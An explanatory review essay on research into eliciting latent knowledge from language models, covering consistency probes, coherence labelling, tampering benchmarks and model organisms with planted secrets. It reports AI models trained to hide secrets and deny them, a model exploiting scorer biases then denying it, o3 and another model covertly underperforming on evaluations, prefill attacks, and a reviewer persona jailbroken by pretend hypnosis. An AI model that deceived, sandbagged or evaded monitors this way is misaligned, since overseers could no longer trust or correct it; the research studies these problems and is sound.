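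ELK is no longer ARC's stated goal. On its website, ARC describes its current work as research into formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour, and neither Christiano's announcement nor Winer's overview presents ELK as the aim. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional part of the research that is mostly on hold. He writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

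The original problem remains. In replies to readers, Christiano explains that people would use ARC's estimator to get the probability that something would look badly wrong if they investigated, not a direct report of whether a model is trying to deceive them. That probability should rise sharply when the model starts to misbehave, but it stays low if the model can arrange things so that even an investigation finds nothing. This is the same problem as the stolen diamond, with an investigation in place of the camera. Christiano still hopes to define the diamond as whatever normally causes a certain pattern of observations, but he describes his thoughts on this as "far from a complete story". He has put it off until ARC can explain networks whose tasks are purely computational, such as chess.

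He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does, but less than 50% likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He told a reader that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

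## Attempt 5: finding truth by consistency

ARC's search for explanations inside networks has yet to produce a method for large trained models. In December 2022, a month after Christiano described that plan, Burns, Ye and colleagues tried a much simpler approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They used a small probe on a language model's activations to try to identify which statements the model represents as true, without using its written answers or any human labels. They saw ELK as a similar problem, but they sought progress on existing models rather than the worst-case solution ARC had asked for.

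A human simulator does well in training because it reproduces the labels people give. Without labels, a reporter isn't rewarded for agreeing with people, but training needs another way to identify the truth, and Burns and colleagues chose logical consistency.

### Contrast pairs and the loss

Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of these is true.
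2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The texts in a pair differ both in their last word and in whether they are true, and this normalisation is meant to remove the difference due to the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the normalised activations into a probability that the text is true.

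Write $p^+$ for the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. The loss for one pair is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

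Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The first term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the second is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a loss of 0.05. To get an answer, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.85. Other probes would score as follows:

| Probe | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
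| Fairly sure of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both texts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Fairly sure of "no" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last probe is wrong about cats but has the same loss as the correct one. CCS can separate the statements into two groups, but it doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues compared both possibilities with the correct answers and reported the better accuracy. This required a small use of labels and meant that the reported accuracy could never be below 50%. They sketched a way to choose without labels but didn't use it in these tests.

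### What it achieved in 2022

The researchers tested six language models of the time on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, with about nine prompt wordings for each. For comparison, they asked the models the same questions directly and adjusted the results so that each answer came up half the time. Direct questioning averaged 67.2% accuracy and CCS averaged 71.2%. These averages exclude one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the trained probe. The accuracy of CCS also varied with prompt wording about half as much as that of direct questioning.

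In the experiment closest to ELK, Burns and colleagues started the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping the model would imitate the mistakes. Most of the models didn't, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have still represented correct answers internally when it gave wrong ones. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may simply have made its answers less accurate. They didn't test any model that was actively lying.

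The fact that the method worked at all matters more than its gain of four points on models that are now long out of date. Many features of a text can be detected in a model's activations, but Burns and colleagues expected few besides truth to be consistent across negations. If they were right, a probe could find the truth without learning what people think, and the same procedure could be used unchanged on questions too hard for people.

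### Any feature fits the loss

A Google DeepMind team that included Vikrant Varma, a prize winner in ARC's contest, tried to build on CCS and ended up disputing this. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over any other way of sorting the questions.

The proof is short. Take any property that a question may or may not have, such as containing an even number of letters. Let $h = 1$ if a question has it and $h = 0$ if it doesn't, and consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

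$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0 + 0.$$

This probe answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters, and no probe can have a lower loss. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Someone can flip a probe's probabilities on whichever questions they like, and so produce any set of answers, without changing the loss. (This needs a small correction to the original formula, which was slightly lopsided.)

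The theorems show only that such probes exist, not that they can be linear or that training would find them. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added prominent features.

Researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, then trained CCS probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Without the extra words, the probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and a substantial number of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by "Banana" and "Shed". Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, two standard methods that look for the strongest pattern in the data and ignore consistency, also found the added words.

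To be consistent, the probe has to respond to a combination of word and label, for instance "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative". A plain banana detector would give 1 to both texts in a pair that contains "Banana", for a loss of 2. Normalisation removes the average effect of the label but leaves such combinations in place.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Another experiment addressed the objection that such a prompt practically tells the model to believe Alice, because in it she gave no opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and earlier examples showed Alice answering correctly except about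 companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes got companies wrong, as Alice would, while remaining accurate on other topics. They differed from the successful probes only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right answers, so the evidence from this experiment is more mixed.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the Alice experiments may have found a representation of her beliefs, or only whether the label at the end of the prompt matched the word attributed to her. They also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than their accuracies would predict, which suggests that the consistency loss contributed little to the results. The contrast pairs may have contributed most. If two texts are identical except for which one is true, truth will often be the strongest remaining difference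 between them.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates CCS and finds that it is unreliable on datasets that fail to isolate a single contrasting feature. CCS might therefore still be useful to researchers who can construct their own data. But the owner of the vault can't check whether her data isolate the truth, because she doesn't know what else the predictor has noticed.

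### The human simulator is consistent too

In the example of the thief who leaves perfect footage behind, the question might be "Is the diamond in the vault?" A probe for the model's latent knowledge might give "Yes" a probability of 0.02 and "No" 0.98, while a probe for what a person would believe might give the reverse. Both have a consistency term of zero and a confidence term of $0.02^2$, so their loss is identical. The loss therefore doesn't favor the direct translator over the human simulator, even though the impossibility theorem for training on feedback doesn't cover CCS, which uses no feedback and looks inside the model.

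More elaborate consistency checks may not distinguish a model's own beliefs from its simulation of a person's beliefs. A powerful model can simulate what people believe, and a sensible person's beliefs obey the same rules of logic as the model's own. Christiano and colleagues had already suspected that a dishonest reporter could pass any set of checks, and Farquhar and colleagues make a similar prediction for future unsupervised methods.

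Burns answered that a model would represent only a few such points of view, so researchers could find them all and then pick out the model's own. For example, on a question too hard for people, a feature that tracks human opinion should be close to 50%, while one that tracks the model's own belief should be close to 0% or 100%. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few, since a model can predict internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. The test on hard questions would also work only when people know that they don't know the answer. In the cases ELK is meant to handle, they may not. The owner watching perfect footage is confident that her diamond is safe, so a feature that tracks her opinion would not be close to 50%.

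### Labels that predict one another

Burns later joined a larger effort at Anthropic with a stronger criterion. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which has a model label a whole dataset so that the labels make sense together. If $D$ is the set of examples $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$, ICM looks for labels with a high score

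$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how easily the model can guess each label from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the model could make every label predictable by giving all the examples the same label.

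Their illustration uses two pairs of opposing claims: one pair about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and one about whether hacking a program's tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Logic requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Any of them would satisfy CCS. ICM scores the one that favours honesty and correct code highest, because those labels fit together under the model's existing concept of harmlessness.

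Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with a bad start, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

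Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS and with training on labels from outside the model, using pretrained Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
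| Telling which of two bloggers is male | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The outside labels are correct answers except in the third row, where one human annotator labeled each example. The blogger task is the most directly relevant to ELK, because the model can do something that people mostly can't. Five annotators were right only about 60% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between replies, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring. The result therefore shows that ICM can recover standards Anthropic already trains for, but it gives little evidence about whether ICM works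 on facts nobody can check.

They reply that mutual predictability addresses the objection that many features are consistent. It does exclude an arbitrary labelling, which no model could predict from examples, but it doesn't obviously exclude "Banana" and "Shed", since a model that sees enough labelled examples can learn that pattern too. What people believe is also highly predictable to a model trained on what people write.

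Wen and colleagues showed one limit of their own method, ICM, by building a dataset in which the poem labelled better is always the one that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing would lead a model to connect the sun with quality. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues add that people still have to describe the task or supply principles, because the method gives them limited control over the result.

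### How hard were the tests?

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of ICM mattered. Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind ICM, was a co-author. The team tried procedures that needed less computation, such as letting the model label some examples, removing contradictions, and showing it those labels when it labels the next batch. A simple combination of these recovered 83–100% of the performance gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. With fine-tuning, it recovered 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

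This makes the ICM results less surprising. In picking the better reply, examples with *random* labels helped the model about as much as examples with correct ones, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the model what the task looked like. When the researchers increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved the model more than the unsupervised methods did. They think larger training runs teach a model something new as well as drawing out what it already knows.

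Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original code and settings, its accuracy at labelling which reply was better rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Stopping at the peak would have required correct answers to check against, but ICM is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. The misconceptions task was also flawed, because the consistency rule used information about which replies to a question had the same correct label. A model that recognised one absurd reply could therefore label the others correctly with no other information about them.

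### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Much the same team then built harder tests. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual datasets are too easy for these methods because truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. The team removed each of these advantages in turn and tested CCS, PCA, and a less compute-intensive stand-in for ICM in which the model repeatedly learns from its own labels. They also tested probes trained on easy statements with known answers, which is close to ARC's baseline strategy.

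In maths problems, they added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, and this lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these changes are less salient to the model than an opinion. The results were worse on political claims from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only combinations of many PCA probes avoided this, and they didn't reliably help elsewhere.

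Rare events were another difficulty. The methods had to rank harmless computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples of which 99% or all were harmless, which is similar to detecting a theft from a vault that has hardly ever been robbed. Every method that learned from these examples had an AUROC of 0.75 or less, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe trained on easy statements reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

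The researchers mixed maths with political opinions, which have no correct answer, to test whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the blog version of the work, reports that the stand-in for ICM marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

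These tests are artificial in places, and they leave out methods that fine-tune the model, so they don't show how ICM would have done. But they expose a practical danger, because people would use unsupervised elicitation where they have no correct answers. If a probe has learned to track politics or somebody's opinion instead of the truth, they may not notice until something goes badly wrong.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends the approach by arguing that the model's pretraining already makes most coherent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, score badly in a search for coherent labels. Models that reason better should also notice subtler contradictions. This is a good reply where the training text contradicts the falsehood, but it is weaker for mistakes that most people share, which the same text supports, and for a new theft that nobody has written about.

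The method's success on a different problem illustrates the difficulty. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to recover the values of different personas. ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy on one set of opinion surveys and 81.9% on another, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for correct labels. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse. Coherence is evidently a good guide to a point of view, but the model can take many points of view, including that of a persona who has been watching the camera footage. To tell whether a method recovers the model's own knowledge or somebody else's opinion, researchers need a model for which they know both.

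## Attempt 6: test models with planted knowledge

Researchers who teach a model a fact know that the model has it. They can then train the model to give a different answer, try a method for recovering the fact, and count how often the method succeeds. They call models built this way "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

### The SmartVault in Python

The closest copy of ARC's vault is in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, August 2023), which turns the vault into short computer programs. *Measurement tampering* means interfering with several measurements so that they all indicate success when the task has failed, as when a thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage.

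In these programs, the vault is a Python list that starts with one diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each take a few actions. Each program then checks whether anything in the vault shines like a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code behind the other two checks so they always pass. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three checks still pass.

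A small language model with 350 million parameters learned to forecast the results of the checks from the code, so it plays the part of the predictor. To turn it into an honest reporter, a method may use two sets of programs:

- 5,000 *trusted* programs contain only simple actions, which never make all three checks pass when the diamond is gone.
- 20,000 *untrusted* programs also contain trickier actions. The method gets the results of the checks but not the truth about the diamond. All checks pass in half of these programs, and in a fifth of that half the diamond is gone.

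Roger and colleagues know which programs are fakes, but they use this knowledge only to evaluate the method. They measure its AUROC, which is how often it gives a program with a safe diamond a higher score than a fake when both pass every check.

Their most promising method uses failed tampering as training data. In 15% of the untrusted programs the checks disagree, which means that somebody has interfered with at least one check. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these programs from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognize tampering that had fooled every check. It reached an AUROC of 0.93. They also used the probe's scores to choose a cut-off that should let through 5% of the fakes, and 3.8% got through. With an AUROC of 0.93, a cut-off that strict must also reject some programs in which the diamond is safe.

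Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how good this is. They write in one place that their best methods almost match a probe trained on the correct answers, and in another that none comes close. Their three other datasets were harder:

| Dataset | What a fake looks like | How the methods did |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target | The AI misses the target and deceives the auditor | Better than simple baselines, but far from perfect |
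| Instructions for editing a text | The edited text has the expected features, but for the wrong reason | Somewhat better than simple baselines |
| Computer functions with test cases | The function passes every test but is wrong | No better than simple baselines |

In the last two datasets, a failed attempt to tamper leaves no clear evidence. If a function fails one of its tests, for instance, the programmer may just have made a mistake. The researchers couldn't tell whether their methods failed because the methods were weak or because these datasets don't resemble real tampering.

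One of the simple baselines, which is close to ARC's baseline strategy, leaves the predictor unchanged and trains a new probe on the trusted examples, where people know the truth. On the stories, this probe did significantly worse than chance, so it tended to rate the AIs that deceived the auditor above those that had earned the money. ARC had only argued that training on easy cases could go wrong, and this result is a small example of it.

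It is less clear how much the vault model knew. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed. They take this as a hint that the model was mostly finding patterns in the data, not using what it had learned about Python. A probe trained on the correct answers could extract the diamond's fate from the model, but that is weaker evidence of knowledge than a model's ability to state the answer.

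ARC's worst case would also defeat the most promising method. ARC's list of hard cases includes tampering that has nothing recognizably in common with any tampering people can detect, and a probe trained on botched attempts would learn nothing useful for detecting it. Roger and colleagues weren't aiming at the worst case. They argue that tampering should be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general, because a plan to tamper can usually fail in a revealing way, whereas an honest plan that fails just produces a bad result. They think reliable detection would solve ELK in nearly all *average* cases, as long as people can measure the outcome well when nobody interferes. They admit that this condition excludes some tasks, such as research in which nobody can recognize good work until the whole problem is solved.

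### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that the tampering benchmark doesn't train any true knowledge into its models. They wanted models that could demonstrably give the right answer but sometimes didn't, so they trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob".

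Bob's mistakes follow rules. In the addition dataset, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 35 + 41 = 76 and accepts 35 + 41 = 86. In another dataset, he thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. The researchers made 12 datasets of this kind and, on each one, trained eight language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. That gave them 96 "quirky" models, all small and old by 2026 standards.

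They then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice's name. On these prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's prompts the two differ, so a probe that detects the correct answer will reject 86, while one that detects the model's upcoming answer will accept it.

Three figures from this work are often quoted, and they measure different things:

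| Figure | Training | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | Alice's questions | Bob's questions | Share of the AUROC gap that the best probe recovered |
| 75% | Alice's easiest questions | Bob's hardest questions | The same |
| 0.95 | Alice's easiest questions | Bob's hardest questions mixed with Alice's hardest | AUROC for detecting which ones are Bob's |

The percentages are not accuracies. The gap runs from a floor to a ceiling, both measured by how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. For the hard questions, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe's AUROC 0.79:

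$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76.$$

(The published 75% comes from the unrounded numbers.) This result comes closest to testing ELK, because the probe had to work on questions that were harder than any it was trained on and that the model answered using Bob's rule.

Probes on the model's middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers, presumably because the model was by then preparing its output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, judged on questions like those used to train it. This rule doesn't require answers to the hard questions, so people could also use it when they don't know those answers.

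Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that looks for truth without labels, did worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. An unsupervised method should have an advantage in the second case, since it can train on hard questions that nobody has answered. In tests on one model, varying the wording by mixing at least ten prompt formats reduced CCS from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe only fell from 87% to 83%.

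The third figure, 0.95, comes from a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection that needs no examples of Bob and does not use the explanations ARC was looking for. The researchers recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them. They flagged any question whose outputs were far from the centre, taking into account how the layers normally vary together.

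However, the 0.95 measures how well the detector separates Bob's prompts from Alice's, and a detector that responded only to the name would score a perfect 1. There is some evidence that this one responded to more than the name, since it did worst on three datasets where the models behaved similarly for Alice and Bob, scoring between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the type of probe. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, reports an average close to 0.99 for the datasets where models had become strongly quirky. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), a follow-up that tried many more detectors, found that they could work very well on some tasks but not on all.

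These results are good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe can find the correct answer. They provide less evidence about the human simulator. People know the answers to these questions about sums and cities, so a probe that detected what a well-informed person would say would score just as well as one that detected the model's knowledge. Bob's prompts rule out only a probe that repeats the model's output.

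### Models that keep a secret

Bob answers wrongly, but nobody trained the quirky models to conceal anything. In May 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word itself never appeared in the training data, so the model had to work it out from the hints. In October they published a larger study with three kinds of secret, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025):

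- One model knows a word, such as "gold", and gives hints about it.
- Another receives an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. It obeys the instruction (to reply in Polish, for example) but won't reveal it.
- A third has learned from its training that the user is a woman, or in another version a man. It gives advice that fits but denies knowing the user's gender.

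The first and third models are versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the second is Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The researchers tested each method by giving its findings to a smaller language model, the auditor, which had to guess the secret.

Some methods use the model's internal activations. The *logit lens* takes the activations at a middle layer and calculates which words the model would produce if it stopped there. *Sparse autoencoders* break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features have a recognizable meaning. For example, features related to women were active while the third model was denying that it knew the user's gender.

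Other methods use only text. In a *prefill attack*, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the *user's* next message, since it may have learned to withhold the secret only when writing as the assistant.

When the auditor asked the models directly, these two simple tricks worked best, revealing the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Methods that look inside the model also helped, but less. Nothing worked well on the secret word at first, though prefill attacks did notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language. Training had apparently suppressed the English word more than the knowledge behind it.

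Cywiński and colleagues explain that looking inside the model did less well because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of the secret. That problem should be smaller in ARC's vault, since the predictor must account for the tampering to forecast the footage. Prefill attacks should also be less useful there, because they work by getting round a habit of refusing, and a human simulator has no such habit. It would complete "The diamond is" with whatever a person would believe.

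The study also found a flaw that could affect any experiment with planted knowledge. In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained the word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, which made the secret word unrealistically easy to find with methods that read activations. For the final version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. A method may therefore succeed because narrow training has made the secret easier to find than ordinary training might.

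### An honest second personality

Dietz, Wale and colleagues, in *Split Personality Training* (February 2026), let the model report on itself. They add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The model first answers the user with the adapter off. Developers then switch it on and insert an instruction to review the answer honestly. The model, now acting as an "honest persona", writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". Since the adapter is off while the model answers, training the persona can't change how the model behaves towards users.

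They were well aware that a persona might turn into a human simulator. If somebody who saw only the answer could have written the training reviews, they argue, the easiest thing for the model to learn would be to imitate that person. They therefore gave the reviewer extra information:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a task with two sets of instructions. One is neutral, and the other encourages a fault. For instance, it might ask the model not to upset the author of an essay.
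2. The model carries out the task under each set of instructions.
3. Claude, which knows which instructions produced which answer, writes a review as if it were the model explaining its own reasons.
4. Claude discards examples in which the fault is too obvious or the model doesn't seem to be aware of it.

The main test used a Llama 3.3 copy, with 70 billion parameters, of a model that Anthropic had built for an "auditing game". Its developers had taught it about invented biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. They trained it to exploit these biases and to deny doing so. Because the biases are invented, a reader who sees an odd remark about a population cannot tell why it is there.

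| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Honest persona that had trained on no similar faults | 96.3% | 95.6% |

This is an impressive result, but some of the improvement over the ordinary Llama may not come from inside knowledge, because only the persona had practised reviewing answers. A fairer comparison would give an outside model the same practice.

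Dietz and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. They swapped the instructions, so that answers written under neutral instructions appeared under biased ones and vice versa. A persona trained on Gemma's own answers and judging them lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. One trained on another model's answers and judging those lost 4.5. The second persona can't have been recalling its own reasoning, because it hadn't written the answers. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning, and conclude that surface cues and self-knowledge mattered about equally. They call this estimate approximate, and it may not apply to the larger model.

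The written reviews are better evidence. Many describe the invented bias behind an answer, and some name the fictional Oxford study that the model had learned about. When the researchers gave the persona an empty conversation and asked about its training, it listed several of its planted habits, such as asking for tips in German. It can't have inferred these from an answer, because the conversation was empty.

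It is less certain that the persona reads the internal states that produced the answer. In the best version, the adapter is on while the model rereads the whole conversation, which slightly changes those states. In another version, the adapter is turned on only after the answer, so the persona works from the original states. This should have made its reports more accurate, but overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. The persona may mostly be recalling what training taught the model about itself. That is still latent knowledge, but a different kind from what a predictor has inferred about one particular theft.

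The persona also did very badly at recognizing made-up statistics unless it had trained on them, though it did well on most other kinds of fault it hadn't seen before. The researchers suspect that a model can invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case there would be no hidden knowledge to report. An automated attacker that targeted the persona directly could get it to pass a harmful answer after about four attempts, often by pretending to hypnotize it. Adding the sentence "I notice I am being jailbroken" to the review let one of the two models tested resist 50 attempts, but it didn't help the other.

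### Reading another model's activations

Dietz and colleagues contrast their method with *Activation Oracles* (2026), by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to explain another model's activations in words. It resembles ARC's reporter more closely than the other systems in these experiments do, since it is a separate part that receives the internal state and answers questions about it. As with the reporter, developers can't tell from its training score whether it will be honest when they can't check its answers.

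A method called MechELK illustrates a different danger, which is that an experiment can seem to recover knowledge that the experimenters supplied. Park, Choi and colleagues (May 2026), in *MechELK*, combine several tools for studying a model's internals, and report better results than CCS or ordinary probes. Their procedure takes the correct answer as one of its inputs:

1. It looks for features that are more active when the correct answer follows the question than when a wrong one does.
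2. It keeps those that make the model more likely to give the correct answer when somebody strengthens them.
3. It strengthens them, and counts a success if the model now gives the correct answer.

Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia. Given "Canberra", the procedure searches for a change that makes the model say "Canberra", then checks whether the model says it. Given "Sydney", it would search for a change that makes the model say "Sydney". To show that the model already knew the answer, the researchers would at least have to show that the procedure fails when they enter wrong answers, and they report no such test. The procedure also wouldn't be usable for ELK, because the owner of the vault would have to know where the diamond is before she could ask.

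The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Park and colleagues give average accuracies of 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS, but the six results in their main table average 83.4% and 74.0%. Their success rates are therefore not evidence that anyone can elicit latent knowledge in this way.

### Why planted knowledge is easier to find

These researchers hid only things that people have words for, such as a diamond in a list, a wrong sum, gold, or the user's gender. Many of ARC's counterexamples depend on a predictor whose concepts don't match human ones, and none of these experiments includes such a mismatch. The logit lens can find a secret only if it corresponds to words in the model's vocabulary. If a model represented tampering only as some unfamiliar pattern in the voltages, the logit lens might give the auditor a list of meaningless words.

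The experimenters also know what they are looking for, which helps their methods. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to expect. For the user's gender, it only had to choose between two answers. They also selected their prefill phrases by trying them on models whose secrets they knew. Dietz and colleagues tried two to four review instructions for each version of the persona and reported the best. For personas trained on the model's own answers, this choice changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. An auditor who didn't know the model's secret couldn't choose the best instruction by checking the results.

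Mallen and colleagues reply that there is no other way to measure progress, because if experts can't answer the questions either, nobody can tell whether a method got them right. Researchers can at best choose questions they can answer and withhold the hard ones from the method, as Mallen's team did with Alice's and Bob's questions. The team adds that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. This is a fair defence of imperfect probes, but not of a human simulator, which makes the same mistakes as people.

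Most of the planted secrets also had little protection. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models only once, and they expect that secrets that arise naturally over many stages of training may be spread more widely through a network and be harder to extract. They also concede that a person might uncover their models' secrets just by talking to the models for long enough. The auditing-game model was a tougher test because its developers had trained it not to confess when questioned, but they had not trained it to hide its knowledge from somebody who could add an adapter to its weights.

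Concealment can also arise without anyone planting it. In a 2025 case documented by Schoen and colleagues and cited by Cywiński and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on a fictional evaluation and then denied it when asked. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model, without saying so, did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that its monitors mostly missed this.

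Roger and colleagues had proposed a more demanding experiment in 2023. Their benchmark uses fixed examples, written by people or generated by AI models, and no AI was under pressure to evade the detector. They suggested instead training an AI by reinforcement learning, with rewards for passing the checks and an incentive to avoid any action the detector would flag. The AI could then learn either to protect the diamond or to tamper in ways the detector misses. Because the vault is a simple program, the researchers could inspect it to see which the AI had learned.

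## Forecasts of whether the programme would deliver by October 2026

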